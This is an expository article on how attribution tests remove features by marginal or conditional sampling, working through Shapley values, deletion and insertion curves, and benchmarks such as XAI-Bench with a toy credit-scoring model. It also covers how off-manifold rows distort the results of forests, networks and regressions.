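# Marginal and conditional sampling for removing features in tests of feature attributions

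## How a feature is removed from a model that needs every input

A feature attribution scores how much each input feature contributed to a machine-learning model's prediction. Researchers usually check these scores with an attribution test, in which they remove the high-scoring features, run the model again and measure how much the output changes. Most models cannot produce an output with a feature missing, so the tester has to replace its value with another. Marginal sampling draws the replacement from the data without regard to the remaining features, while conditional sampling draws it from the values that occur together with those features. The two methods can lead to different conclusions about the same attribution, and researchers have argued since at least 2019 over which to use.

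### One applicant, five columns

A lender might use a model that predicts the probability of default from five columns: income, savings, loan amount, monthly instalment and number of missed payments. The model gives one applicant a 40% chance of default, and the lender refuses the loan. An attribution for this applicant assigns a number to each of the five columns. Income might get a large positive number because it pushed the prediction up, while loan amount might get a number close to zero.

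In the United States, attribution scores can affect what a lender tells an applicant who is refused credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires the creditor to state the "principal reasons" for a refusal, and under the official interpretation of the rule those reasons must accurately describe the factors the creditor actually scored. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine a procedure in which researchers at the bank Wells Fargo pick the reasons from the largest attribution scores. With this procedure, wrong scores can put wrong reasons in the letter to the applicant. The paper also notes that the federal consumer regulator withdrew its guidance on complex credit algorithms in 2025, but that the duty to give accurate reasons still stands.

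Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, point out that researchers rarely have true attribution scores to check against. As a proxy, researchers remove a feature and measure how much the predicted probability drops. In that paper's models, each output was a sum of terms, one per feature, so setting a term's coefficient to zero deleted the term without putting anything in its place. With an ordinary image classifier, the tester has to simulate removal, such as by painting pixels black or giving them an average value.

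The lender is in the same position. A model trained on five columns has no defined output for four. (Some software accepts blank cells, but a blank then works as another input value, with an effect learned from the training data.) Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, a review that fits 26 explanation methods into one scheme, therefore define removal by its result. Removing features must produce a new function whose output does not depend on the values of those features. Blurring part of a photograph fails this definition because the blurred patch still depends on the original pixels.

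### What goes in the gap

Write x for the applicant's row, S for the set of features kept, and x_S for their values.

The simplest replacement is a fixed value, such as the column's mean or zero. It takes one run of the model, but the choice of value can be arbitrary. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, give the example of a linear model with gender as an input and zero as the replacement. A man's attribution for gender is 0 if men are coded as 0 and −10 if they are coded as 1, although the two versions of the model make identical predictions. Using the mean avoids this problem, but the mean of a two-valued column falls between male and female, a value that appears nowhere in the data.

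The setting sometimes helps with the choice of reference values. The Wells Fargo procedure replaces an applicant's values with those of an approved reference profile, and its illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each predictor. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile much closer to the approval threshold. A refusal letter should show where the application fell short of approval, and one of the regulator's examples compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score.

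Instead of using a fixed value, the tester can draw many replacements at random and average the model's outputs. Suppose the tester removes loan amount and monthly instalment together. The product of marginals draws each feature separately, taking the loan amount from one past applicant and the instalment from another, so the two may contradict each other. A joint marginal draw copies both from the same past applicant, so they still match. But they may not match the income that the tester kept, so this method can also produce implausible rows. The two methods are identical when the tester removes only one feature. From here on, "marginal sampling" without further qualification means the joint draw.

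A conditional draw takes replacement values from people who resemble the applicant on the kept features. If the applicant's low income is kept, the replacement loan amount comes from the amounts that low-income applicants request. To sample this way, the tester generally has to estimate from the data how the features depend on each other.

### Two value functions

Averaging the model's output over the draws gives the value function v(S), the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. For marginal sampling it is

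v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)],

where f is the model and X_rest stands for the removed features, drawn from the data without looking at x_S. The computation is easy. Paste the applicant's kept values over the same columns in, say, a thousand past rows, run the model on all of them and take the average. For conditional sampling the value function is

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S],

the average prediction among people who share the applicant's kept values.

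Both kinds of sampling have other names in the literature. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) calls the marginal version interventional and the conditional version observational. The word "interventional" comes from causal inference, but here the tester changes only the model's inputs, not anything about the actual borrower. Confusingly, *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) uses "interventional conditional expectations" to mean marginal sampling.

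Both functions equal the model's actual prediction when every feature is kept, and its average prediction over the data when none is. They can differ only when some features are kept and others removed. Even then, they agree if the removed features are independent of the kept ones, because x_S doesn't change the distribution from which the removed features are drawn. Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two agree only when all features are mutually independent. That is true if the agreement has to hold for every possible model, but less independence can be enough for a particular model. If the lender's model used only missed payments, and missed payments were independent of the other four columns, the two functions would agree however closely instalments followed loan amounts.

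A model with two columns is small enough to work through by hand. Half of the lender's past applicants have low income and half have low savings, and the two usually go together:

| Income | Savings | Share of past applicants | Predicted chance of default |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | 45% | 40% |
| low | high | 5% | 30% |
| high | low | 5% | 20% |
| high | high | 45% | 10% |

The refused applicant is low on both. Keep income and remove savings. A marginal draw gives low savings half the time, so v = ½ × 40 + ½ × 30 = 35. A conditional draw comes only from the people with low income, nine in ten of whom also have low savings, so v = 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 30 = 39. The same arithmetic fills in the rest:

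| Features kept | v(S), marginal | v(S), conditional |
|---|---|---|
| none | 25 | 25 |
| income | 35 | 39 |
| savings | 30 | 38 |
| both | 40 | 40 |

### Shapley values

Many attribution methods turn v(S) into scores with a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. Here the members are features. Start with no features known, add them one at a time in some order, and note how much v rises or falls when feature i arrives. Then average over all possible orders:

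φ_i = (1/d!) × Σ_R [v(S_R ∪ {i}) − v(S_R)]

In this formula d is the number of features, R runs over the d! orders, and S_R is the set of features that come before i in order R.

Two features can be added in two orders, and a feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over both. With marginal sampling, income raises v from 25 to 35 when it comes first and from 30 to 40 when it comes second, so its value is 10. Savings adds 5 in either position, so its value is 5. With conditional sampling, income adds 14 when it comes first (25 to 39) but only 2 when it comes second (38 to 40), because the low savings already indicate that income is probably low. Its value is therefore 8. Savings adds 13 when it comes first and 1 when it comes second, so its value is 7. Both pairs of values sum to 15, the gap between this applicant's prediction and the average one, but conditional sampling divides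 it almost evenly.

This toy model is linear, with low income adding 20 points and low savings adding 10. A linear model's average output equals its output at the average inputs, so marginal sampling gives the same result as replacing each removed feature with its mean. Chen and colleagues (2020) write the marginal Shapley value for a linear model as β_i(x_i − μ_i), the feature's coefficient times its value minus its mean. For income that is 20 × (1 − ½) = 10, as before. The shortcut does not hold for nonlinear models in general.

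In game theory, a member's "marginal contribution" is the change in v when that member joins. The term is unrelated to the marginal distribution and also applies when v comes from conditional sampling, so "change in v" is clearer.

### Deletion, insertion and faithfulness correlation

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed the deletion and insertion tests for image classifiers, with pixels as the features. In the deletion test, the tester ranks the features by attribution and removes them one at a time, highest first, until none are left, recording the output after each removal. The score is the area under the curve of output against the share of features removed. If the ranking puts the influential features first, the output drops early and the area is small, so a lower score is better.

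In the two-column example with marginal sampling, removing income first takes the prediction from 40 to 30 and then to 25. Joining those points with straight lines gives an area of 31.25 under the curve. If savings is removed first, the prediction goes from 40 to 35 and then to 25, and the area is 33.75. A smaller area is better, so an attribution that ranks income first scores better on the test.

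The insertion test instead starts with every feature removed and restores them in order of attribution, and a larger area under the curve is better. Restoring income first takes the output from 25 to 35 to 40. Both scoring rules apply to curves of the predicted class's probability. Covert and colleagues plot the model's loss, its error on the true label, so a good deletion curve is high and a good insertion curve is low.

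Petsiuk and colleagues used a different replacement in each test. For deletion, they set pixels to a constant, because blurring a small region left enough information for a good classifier to infer what was missing. For insertion, they started from a blurred copy of the image, because an oval patch of restored pixels on a plain canvas might lead the classifier to predict a balloon.

Faithfulness correlation doesn't require ranking the features. The tester removes one feature at a time, restoring each before removing the next, and correlates the resulting output changes with the attribution scores. The five-column lender would get five pairs of numbers and one correlation coefficient, where a value near 1 is good. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola computed such correlations between relevance scores and drops in predicted probability. Liu and colleagues use the absolute size of the output change but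 keep the sign of the attribution scores, so a feature that strongly lowers a prediction can hurt the correlation even when its negative score is right. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) describes a variant in which the tester replaces random, equal-sized groups of features with baseline values and correlates the output changes with the groups' summed scores.

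### Removal inside the method and inside the test

Computing a Shapley value already requires removing features, since v(S) is evaluated without the features outside S. A test of that Shapley value then removes features again, and it need not use the same removal method.

The widely used SHAP method illustrates the first decision. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced it in 2017, defined its scores with conditional expectations. Because those are hard to compute, they suggested using marginal ones in practice, and marginal sampling became the default in the software. Other attribution methods use the model's gradients and may not remove any features, but testing their scores by deletion still requires replacing the deleted features' values.

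Whoever runs the test makes the second decision. In the 2020 paper, Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict defaults on loans from the lending site LendingClub and computed both marginal and conditional Shapley values for each applicant. They then evaluated both with the same deletion test, setting up to ten features to their means in order of Shapley value and tracking the predicted log odds of default. Covert and colleagues instead varied the test, scoring the same explanations of handwritten-digit predictions under three ways of removing pixels. The benchmark library of Liu and colleagues offers marginal and conditional sampling for all its metrics, including faithfulness correlation.

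Switching from marginal to conditional sampling changes the result of the deletion test on the two-column loan model, even with the same model and applicant. Under conditional sampling, removing income first lowers the prediction from 40 to only 38, and then removing savings lowers it to 25, which gives an area of 35.25. Removing savings first gives an area of 35.75. Income still comes out ahead, but by 0.5 points instead of the 2.5 points under marginal sampling.

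## What an attribution test measures under marginal and conditional sampling

Both columns affected the loan model's prediction, so neither ranking of them was clearly wrong. A model that ignores one of its inputs is a better check on the tests, because we know the right ranking in advance.

Suppose a lender records each applicant's income, x1, and savings, x2, but computes the score from income alone, using the model f = x1. Each variable follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. One applicant is at (1, 1), one standard deviation above average on both variables, and gets a score of 1.

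This formula holds for every possible row, including combinations of income and savings that never occur, so the model has no extrapolation error (unreliable output on inputs unlike its training data). Any difference between the two samplings in this example therefore comes from the sampling itself.

### Removing one feature from a model that uses only one

When a test removes income and keeps savings, a marginal draw takes the income of a random applicant, which is 0 on average, so the expected output falls by 1. A conditional draw takes the income of an applicant whose savings are also 1. Such applicants have an average income of 0.9, so the expected output falls by only 0.1. Removing savings instead doesn't change the output under either kind of sampling, because the model never uses the replacement value.

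| Features kept | v(S), marginal | v(S), conditional |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| income (x1) | 1 | 1 |
| savings (x2) | 0 | 0.9 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The two samplings differ in only one row of the table, but this changes the Shapley values. With marginal sampling, income adds 1 whether it comes first or second, so income gets 1 and savings gets 0. With conditional sampling, income adds 1 when it comes first and 0.1 when it comes second, which averages to 0.55. Savings adds 0.9 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, which averages to 0.45. For a general correlation ρ between 0 and 1, the conditional values for this applicant are 1 − ρ/2 for income and ρ/2 for savings, which approach an equal split as ρ approaches 1. Researchers disagree about whether a feature the model doesn't use should get this credit.

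Savings has a conditional Shapley value of 0.45 even though removing it alone has no effect under conditional sampling. The Shapley value also includes the case where savings is known and income is not. A test that removes one feature at a time never covers that case, so its results can differ from Shapley values even when both use the same sampling.

### The deletion test loses resolution

The right ranking puts income first. Running the deletion test on both rankings gives these outputs and areas:

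| Removed first | Outputs, marginal | Area | Outputs, conditional | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| income (right) | 1, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 1, 0.9, 0 | 0.70 |
| savings (wrong) | 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 |

The right ranking's area is smaller than the wrong one's by 0.50 under marginal sampling but by only 0.05 under conditional sampling, so the conditional test barely separates the two rankings.

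A small gap is also harder to measure. The tester estimates the output after removing income by averaging random draws, and needs enough of them to distinguish that average from 1. For the difference to reach two standard errors, the tester needs 4 marginal draws or 76 conditional draws. More draws won't help if the tester has the wrong conditional distribution. A tester who estimates the average income of these savers as 1.0 instead of 0.9 will find no difference between the rankings.

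For some applicants, the wrong ranking does better under the conditional test. For example, a person at (1, 1.2) has slightly higher savings than their income would suggest. People with savings of 1.2 have an average income of 1.08, so removing income raises the expected output from 1 to 1.08. The area is then 0.79 for the right ranking and 0.75 for the wrong one. This reversal occurs for about 36% of applicants with above-average income. Averaged over all applicants with above-average income, the right ranking still does better by about 0.08, compared with 0.40 under marginal sampling. A tester who uses conditional removal should therefore average over many rows and give little weight to any single row.

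The insertion test has the same weakness. Restoring income first gives an area of 0.75 under either sampling method, while restoring savings first gives 0.25 under marginal sampling and 0.70 under conditional. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) defines deletion as removing the least important feature first, with a curve that tracks how far the output has moved from the original. It proves that if both tests use the same replacement method, the insertion area is exactly 1 minus the deletion area, so running the second test adds no information. Deletion usually removes the most important feature first, however, and with more than two features the two tests then evaluate different subsets and can disagree.

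Both tests also ignore the sizes of the scores. The attributions (1, 0) and (0.55, 0.45) both rank income first, so they get identical results on every deletion and insertion test, whichever sampling the tester uses.

*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes a similar loss of resolution in tests that retrain the model after each removal, where performance drops only once all the relevant features are gone.

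When the tester removes several features at once, joint draws and the product of marginals can also give different results. *InstaSHAP* (2025) uses the model f = x + xy to show how correlation and interaction combine. If x and y are standard normal with correlation 0.9, removing both leaves an expected output of 0.9 with joint draws and 0 with the product of marginals, because the average of xy equals the correlation between the drawn values. The deletion curve therefore ends at a different height under each method, even though no feature is left to condition on. This can't happen with f = x1, which uses only one feature.

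### Two questions about the same model

The marginal test measures how much the model's output would change if one input were replaced with an unrelated value and the others stayed the same. The result is 1 for income and 0 for savings, which correctly describes f = x1.

The conditional test measures how much the expected output would change for someone who no longer knew this value but could still infer it from the others. An analyst who knows the applicant's savings and the correlation can predict the score as 0.9, so losing the income figure changes the expected output little. *shapr* (2025), a description of software for conditional Shapley values, says that a Shapley value can be read roughly as the change in the prediction caused by *knowing* a feature's value.

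The conditional test is therefore working correctly when it scores the two rankings almost equally, because savings is nearly as informative as income about this model's output. The result is misleading only if someone takes it as evidence that the model uses savings.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that most disagreement between faithfulness tests arises because the tests check different claims about the model. They write eight tests in a common notation with three parts: which altered inputs the test compares with the original, how it evaluates each change in output, and how it combines those evaluations. In their view, tests that differ in these parts check different claims, and checking the measurements more carefully won't make them agree. They leave open whether the choice of replacement values is part of the claim or the measurement.

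In the two-feature example, the choice of sampling method seems to be part of the claim, because even with unlimited data the effect of removing income would still be 1 under marginal sampling and 0.1 under conditional sampling. If two testers instead estimated the conditional average as 0.88 and 0.92, they would be measuring the same quantity with different errors, and more data would bring their estimates closer together.

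Tests that use the same replacement values can still rank attributions differently. Shanklin and colleagues construct a four-feature model in which every removed feature takes the same baseline value, and score three attributions of one prediction on three tests. Each attribution comes first on a different test. The first test checks whether the attribution scores predict the effect of changing each feature alone, the second whether removing the top two features lowers the output, and the third whether keeping only those two preserves it.

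### Averaging outputs before or after taking the absolute change

Each removal produces many draws and therefore many outputs. The tester can average the outputs first and then measure how far that average is from the original prediction. Or the tester can measure the size of the change for each draw and average the sizes:

|E[f(x′)] − f(x)|  or  E|f(x′) − f(x)|

Here x′ is the row with replacement values filled in. The two formulas give different results. Averaging the outputs first gives the changes of 1 and 0.1 from above. If we instead measure the change for each draw and then average, replacement incomes of 2 and 0 each count as a change of 1. Those two draws cancel when the outputs are averaged first.

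For a normal distribution the average absolute change has an exact formula. Let δ be the distance between the original output and the average output after removal, and σ the standard deviation of the outputs. Then

E|f(x′) − f(x)| = σ√(2/π) · exp(−δ²/2σ²) + δ(1 − 2Φ(−δ/σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Marginal sampling has δ = 1 and σ = 1, which gives about 1.17. Conditional sampling has δ = 0.1 and σ = √0.19 ≈ 0.44, which gives about 0.36. The effect of removing income was ten times as large under marginal sampling, but now it is only about three times as large.

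Averaging absolute changes also prevents the reversals described above. If the applicant's savings are 1.11, the average income of similar savers is almost exactly 1. Removing income then leaves the average output almost unchanged, so a test that averages the outputs before comparing them with the original finds almost no effect from income, the only feature the model uses. The average absolute change is still about 0.35 for income, and it is always zero for savings.

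The drawback is that an absolute change has no direction. An applicant with exactly average income and savings has marginal Shapley values of (0, 0), since nothing about that person moves the score away from the average. Removing income still produces an average absolute change of 0.80 under marginal sampling. This shows that the model depends on income, but not why this applicant's score differs from anyone else's.

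Published tests use both orders. Liu and colleagues average outputs first in their faithfulness correlation. Shanklin and colleagues compare two tests that perturb the highest-ranked features. The area over the perturbation curve, which image researchers introduced to measure how quickly a class score drops, averages signed changes. The prediction gap on important features, part of the *OpenXAI* (2022) benchmark, averages absolute changes.

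The prediction gap ignores the sign of each change in the prediction because, for continuous features, the test adds random noise centred on zero to the existing values. With f = x1, the increases and decreases cancel, so a signed average would be zero however strongly the model depended on income. The noise is also independent of savings, so correlation between the columns does not affect the result for this model.

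### XAI-Bench

In 2021 Liu and colleagues released XAI-Bench, a library of artificial datasets and metrics for comparing attribution methods. The distribution of the artificial data is known, so the tester can condition on any set of features without estimating the conditional distribution. Estimates from real data may be poor where rows are scarce.

The main experiments use normally distributed features with the same adjustable correlation ρ between every pair. Conditional draws are easy to make because a normal distribution remains normal after conditioning. The researchers compute labels from the features with a chosen function, then train a model on the features and labels. They define their metrics with conditional sampling and treat the marginal versions as an alternative.

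Besides faithfulness correlation, the library includes four metrics:

- **Correlation with true Shapley values** compares the attribution with Shapley values calculated from the known distribution.
- **Monotonicity** adds features in order of importance and counts how often a step changes the output more than the next step does. (The text describes it this way, although the printed formula has the inequality reversed.)
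- **Infidelity** uses the attribution scores to predict how the output will respond to noisy changes in the features, and measures the squared error.
- **Remove-and-retrain** fits a new model after each removal.

One experiment uses five features with ρ = 0.5. The label is a sum of sin(x1), |x2|, x3² and an exponential of x4, while the fifth feature contributes nothing. The researchers trained a small neural network on 1,000 rows, explained its predictions for 100 others and repeated the experiment ten times. The averages for four of the metrics were:

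| Method | Faithfulness | Correlation with true Shapley values | Monotonicity | Infidelity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.525 | 0.114 |
| SHAP | 0.651 | 0.810 | 0.537 | 0.050 |
| SHAPR | 0.799 | 0.930 | 0.550 | 0.036 |
| LIME | 0.524 | 0.711 | 0.517 | 0.053 |
| MAPLE | 0.478 | 0.530 | 0.543 | 0.019 |
| L2X | 0.000 | −0.014 | 0.535 | 0.025 |
| breakDown | 0.110 | −0.127 | 0.562 | 0.126 |

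SHAP treats the features as independent, while SHAPR accounts for the dependence between them when estimating Shapley values. LIME and MAPLE explain a prediction by approximating the model near the row being explained. L2X selects features that share information with the output, and breakDown picks features greedily by their effect on it.

SHAPR scores higher than SHAP on both correlation metrics, by 0.148 on faithfulness and by 0.120 on correlation with the true Shapley values. Some of this advantage may arise because both SHAPR and the test use the dependence between features. The "true" values are conditional Shapley values, so even exact marginal Shapley values would have had a correlation below 1 with them.

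The infidelity and monotonicity columns are harder to interpret. L2X has the second-best infidelity score, yet its attributions don't correlate with the effects of removing features or with the true Shapley values. On monotonicity, random attributions score 0.525 and the best method scores only 0.562, so the metric hardly distinguishes good attributions from random ones.

The two-feature example suggests one reason. Under conditional sampling, adding income first changes the output by 1, and then adding savings changes it by 0. Adding savings first changes the output by 0.9, and then adding income changes it by 0.1. The changes shrink in both cases, so the right and wrong rankings both get a perfect monotonicity score. Under marginal sampling, adding savings first changes the output by 0, and then adding income changes it by 1, so the wrong ranking, which puts savings first, gets a score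 of zero.

Liu and colleagues also built a more realistic dataset of artificial wines, generated to match the correlations among 11 measurements of real wines. For a decision tree trained on this data, SHAP scored 0.534 on faithfulness and SHAPR 0.528, a difference well within the variation between trials. SHAPR's attributions still correlated clearly better with the true Shapley values, at 0.945 compared with 0.825 for SHAP. Modelling dependence helped recover conditional Shapley values here, but it didn't improve faithfulness, which is tested by removing one feature at a time.

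### Why faithfulness falls as correlation rises

The researchers also varied ρ, the correlation between features. On data with linear labels, most methods had a faithfulness above 0.9 when the features were independent. Scores generally fell as correlation rose, and at ρ = 0.99 LIME had lost up to about 90% of its score. MAPLE's scores stayed fairly steady on the two kinds of nonlinear data. When a linear regression replaced the neural network, most methods did well up to ρ = 0.75.

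Liu and colleagues conclude that explainers become less faithful as features become more correlated, but the test also changes as correlation increases. Under conditional sampling, faithfulness correlation compares attributions with the effect of the part of a feature's value that the other features don't predict. With five equally correlated features, the standard deviation of that part is 0.77 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.11 at ρ = 0.99. At high correlation, an attribution that describes how the model uses the whole value is therefore compared with the effect of a small part of it.

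Changing the lender's model shows how this can lower the score of a correct attribution. If the model uses both columns, f = x1 + 2·x2, an applicant at (1, 0.8) has marginal Shapley values of 1 for income and 1.6 for savings. If the columns were independent, removing them one at a time would change the expected output by those amounts. With the same model and attribution but a correlation of 0.9, conditional removal changes it by 0.28 for income and 0.20 for savings, which reverses their order.

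The falling curves in XAI-Bench therefore don't show by themselves that the explanations got worse. The neural network's curves may also reflect extrapolation error, since SHAP runs the model on rows that would almost never occur in highly correlated data. Plotting the marginal version of the metric beside the conditional one would show how much of the fall depends on the test's sampling method.

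### Later benchmarks

Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks*, ran XAI-Bench on newer networks designed for tabular data, but did not report results by correlation. On linear data, SHAP and LIME both scored 0.79 on faithfulness, while random scores got 0.58. In the original experiments, the faithfulness of random scores was close to zero, so the two sets of numbers can't be on the same scale. Most of the ranking metrics barely separated the methods, but infidelity, adjusted for the size of the perturbations, separated them much more clearly. The paper's own method did best on infidelity, which is less surprising because it trains the network with a penalty on nearly the same quantity.

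Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, do vary the correlation. They generate eight normally distributed features, set the correlation between neighbouring ones to 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9, and measure the average error against exact conditional Shapley values. They leave out marginal Shapley values because they are comparing ways to estimate conditional ones. If the benchmark included the two-feature example, the marginal answer (1, 0) would have an average error of 0.45, even though it describes exactly how the model uses its inputs.

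Two other tabular benchmarks from 2026 take their correct answers from a known function or from the model's responses. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) divides each feature's range into 100 steps. It defines a feature's true importance as the change in output when its value moves down one step and the other features stay the same. For f = x1, the importance is 0.01 for income and 0 for savings, however strongly the two are correlated.

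*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) instead derives the answers from the function that generated the labels. Of the 20 features, 14 or 15 are pure noise, and one metric is the share of attribution assigned to them. For SHAP, that share was 16% on a linear task and about 50% on a task with interactions. The benchmark does not vary correlation. If a noise feature were strongly correlated with a useful one, this metric would count as error any credit that conditional Shapley values gave the noise feature. In the lender's case, that credit would be 45% of the total.

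A network trained on labels from a known function can fit the data well and still learn a different function. *XAI-Units* (2025) avoids this problem by pairing its artificial datasets with handcrafted models that are perfectly accurate. The lender's model f = x1 is a very small example of the same approach.

*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) evaluates attributions against another standard, the causal effect of each feature. When one feature causes another, conditional SHAP can give both the same score because it ignores the direction of the dependence. A correlation of 0.9 between income and savings doesn't show which one affects the other, so conditional sampling can't distinguish the two cases.

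## How marginal sampling creates implausible rows in tabular data

The formula f = x1 works for every possible row, but a trained model may not, because its training data contained only combinations of values that real applicants have. Marginal sampling often produces other combinations, so the test result depends partly on the model's outputs for rows that are off-manifold, meaning their combination of values has little or no probability under the data distribution.

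### Where the implausible rows come from

Correlated measurements are the simplest source of implausible rows. Suppose again that income and savings are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9. Among real applicants, the difference x1 − x2 has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.1) ≈ 0.45, so the two values differ by at most 1.34 for 99.7% of them. If the tester draws one column independently of the other, the standard deviation of the difference rises to √2 ≈ 1.41, and about 34% of the resampled rows fall outside that band. For a general correlation ρ, the share outside the corresponding 99.7% band is 2(1 − Φ(3√(1 − ρ))), which gives 3% at ρ = 0.5, 13% at 0.75 and 76% at 0.99.

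The share of unrealistic rows in the test is also larger for more unusual applicants. If the tester keeps savings and redraws income, 18% of the rows fall outside the band for an applicant with exactly average savings, 38% for one whose savings are one standard deviation above average, and 75% for one at two standard deviations above.

When columns are logically constrained, marginal sampling can produce rows that are impossible, not just rare. For example, it can easily put an age of 22 and 30 years of employment in the same row. Suppose applicants' ages are spread evenly from 20 to 60, and each person's years of employment are spread evenly between zero and the number of years since they turned 18. Redrawing either column then gives an impossible row 23% of the time. The correlation between the two columns is only 0.63, so a tester who looked only at correlations might not expect this.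 *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of retired children and people who graduated from high school before they were born.

Totals and their parts are worse. If the lender's table has columns for mortgage debt, other debt and total debt, replacing any one of them almost always breaks the sum. There are eight ways to keep or remove three columns, and the sum survives in only two of them, when the tester keeps all three or copies all three from the same past applicant. (A conditional draw has the opposite problem. Two of the columns determine the third, so the draw puts back the value that the tester removed, and nothing changes.)

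One-hot encoding turns a category into several columns of zeros and ones. Housing status might become four columns, for owner, renter, living with family and other, with a single 1 among them. If the four are equally common and the tester draws each column separately, only 42% of the rows have exactly one 1. The rest describe people with no housing status or with several. If the tester redraws only the renter column for a renter, three draws out of four leave that person with no housing status.

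Drawing the removed columns jointly from their marginal distribution avoids only some implausible rows, because computing Shapley values or deletion curves includes steps where one of two related columns is removed and the other is kept.

### How forests, networks and regressions extrapolate

An off-manifold row does no harm if the model handles it correctly. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, therefore separate two effects. The first arises even when the function is known exactly, because changing one feature while holding a correlated one fixed may be unrealistic. They call this effect inescapable, and whether it matters depends on the application. The second, extrapolation error, is a bias that appears when the function is an estimate, such as a random forest, and the tester runs it on rows far from its training data. In their example, a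 model includes both gender and pregnancy status, and redrawing pregnancy status means running the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

The size of the error depends on the kind of model. A decision tree divides the feature space into rectangles and outputs the average label of the training rows in each one. No training rows have high x1 and low x2, so the rectangle that covers this corner must extend far enough to include rows from elsewhere. In one tree it may extend to rows where both values are high, and in another to rows where both are low. A random forest averages many such trees. Suppose the label equals x1, on a scale from 0 to 1. The correct output at (0.9, 0.1) is then 0.9, but some trees will output about 0.9 and others about 0.1, so the forest will output something in between.

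Hooker and Mentch (2019) showed this in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, an earlier version of the same paper. They trained forests on 200 rows in which the two features had a correlation of 0.9 and the label was x1 plus a little noise. Within the training data, the forests' contour lines were close to vertical, as they should be, so changing x2 made little difference to the predictions. Outside the data, the lines became diagonal, so a test that moves rows there by changing x2 will measure an effect of x2, even though the label doesn't depend on it.

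Neural networks failed differently from forests. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 small networks on the same kind of data, and the networks' predictions differed more from one another farther from the training rows. They suspect that the networks behave somewhat like high-degree polynomials, which swing widely outside the range of their data. A forest's error is therefore largely a bias that recurs in each newly trained forest, while a network's error can change from one training run to the next. A tester usually has only one network to explain and can't average out this variation.

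Regressions that multiply features can make much larger errors on implausible rows. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression with all pairwise products to the Boston Housing data, where the average house value is about 22.5. It was the best of their three selected models on held-out houses, explaining 92% of the variance, against 85% for a neural network and 80% for a random forest. For one house with a market value of 8.8, the regression predicted 6.0, but the SHAP value for the property-tax column was 448. One of the predictions used to calculate that SHAP value was −1,000, although a house's value cannot be negative.

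The forest in the same study was much less affected, because a forest's output is an average of training labels and can't leave their range. Its errors are smaller but also harder to notice. Borgonovo and colleagues compare the distribution of predictions on resampled rows with that on real rows. The regression's errors show up there as a long tail, but a forest that outputs 0.5 instead of 0.9 doesn't produce one.

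Suppose the lender's trained model equals x1 inside the band but outputs the average of income and savings outside it, as a forest might. It differs from f = x1 for only 0.3% of real applicants, so a check on held-out data would probably miss the error. But for the applicant at (1, 1), the error changes the marginal Shapley values from 1 for income and 0 for savings to 0.64 and 0.36. In the deletion test, it reduces the right ranking's lead over the wrong one from 0.50 to 0.14. Conditional sampling almost never leaves the band, so its results hardly change.

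### How large the distortion is

Hooker and Mentch measured the effect on a known function with ten features. The label was a weighted sum of the features plus a little noise. The weights were 1 for x1 to x5, and 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5 for x6 to x10. Each feature was uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The researchers varied the correlation between x1 and x2 and kept the other features independent. They trained a random forest, a small neural network and a linear regression on 2,000 rows and repeated this 50 times.

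They scored each feature with permutation importance, which shuffles one column across the rows and records how much the model's error rises. This is marginal sampling applied to one feature at a time. For a linear model fitted by least squares, the expected result is

2β_j² × Σ(x_ij − x̄_j)²,

where β_j is the fitted coefficient of feature j and the sum runs over the rows. The other features don't appear in the formula, so correlation should leave the ranking alone.

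With independent features, all three models ranked the features correctly. At a correlation of 0.9, the linear regression still did, but the forest and the network ranked x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, although all five have the same weight. They often ranked x1 and x2 above x9 too, whose weight is 20% larger. If rank 1 is the least important feature and rank 10 the most important, x1 and x2 should have an average rank of 6. Placing both above x3, x4 and x5 raises this to 7.5, and placing them above x9 as well raises it to 8.5.

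In a second experiment, the researchers lowered the weights of x1 and x2 to 0.8, which makes their correct average rank 4, and used between 100 and 5,000 rows. As the data grew, the distortion disappeared for low correlations but only shrank for high ones, where the average rank stayed at 5 or above. Hooker and colleagues point out that someone who repeatedly drops the lowest-ranked feature could therefore keep two nearly redundant columns and throw away a more useful one.

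Hooker and Mentch note that extrapolation explains why an irrelevant feature gets credit, but not why x1 and x2 both get more credit when they matter equally. When two useful features are positively correlated, their combined signal is stronger, so the trees split on them more often and fit them better near the edges of the data.

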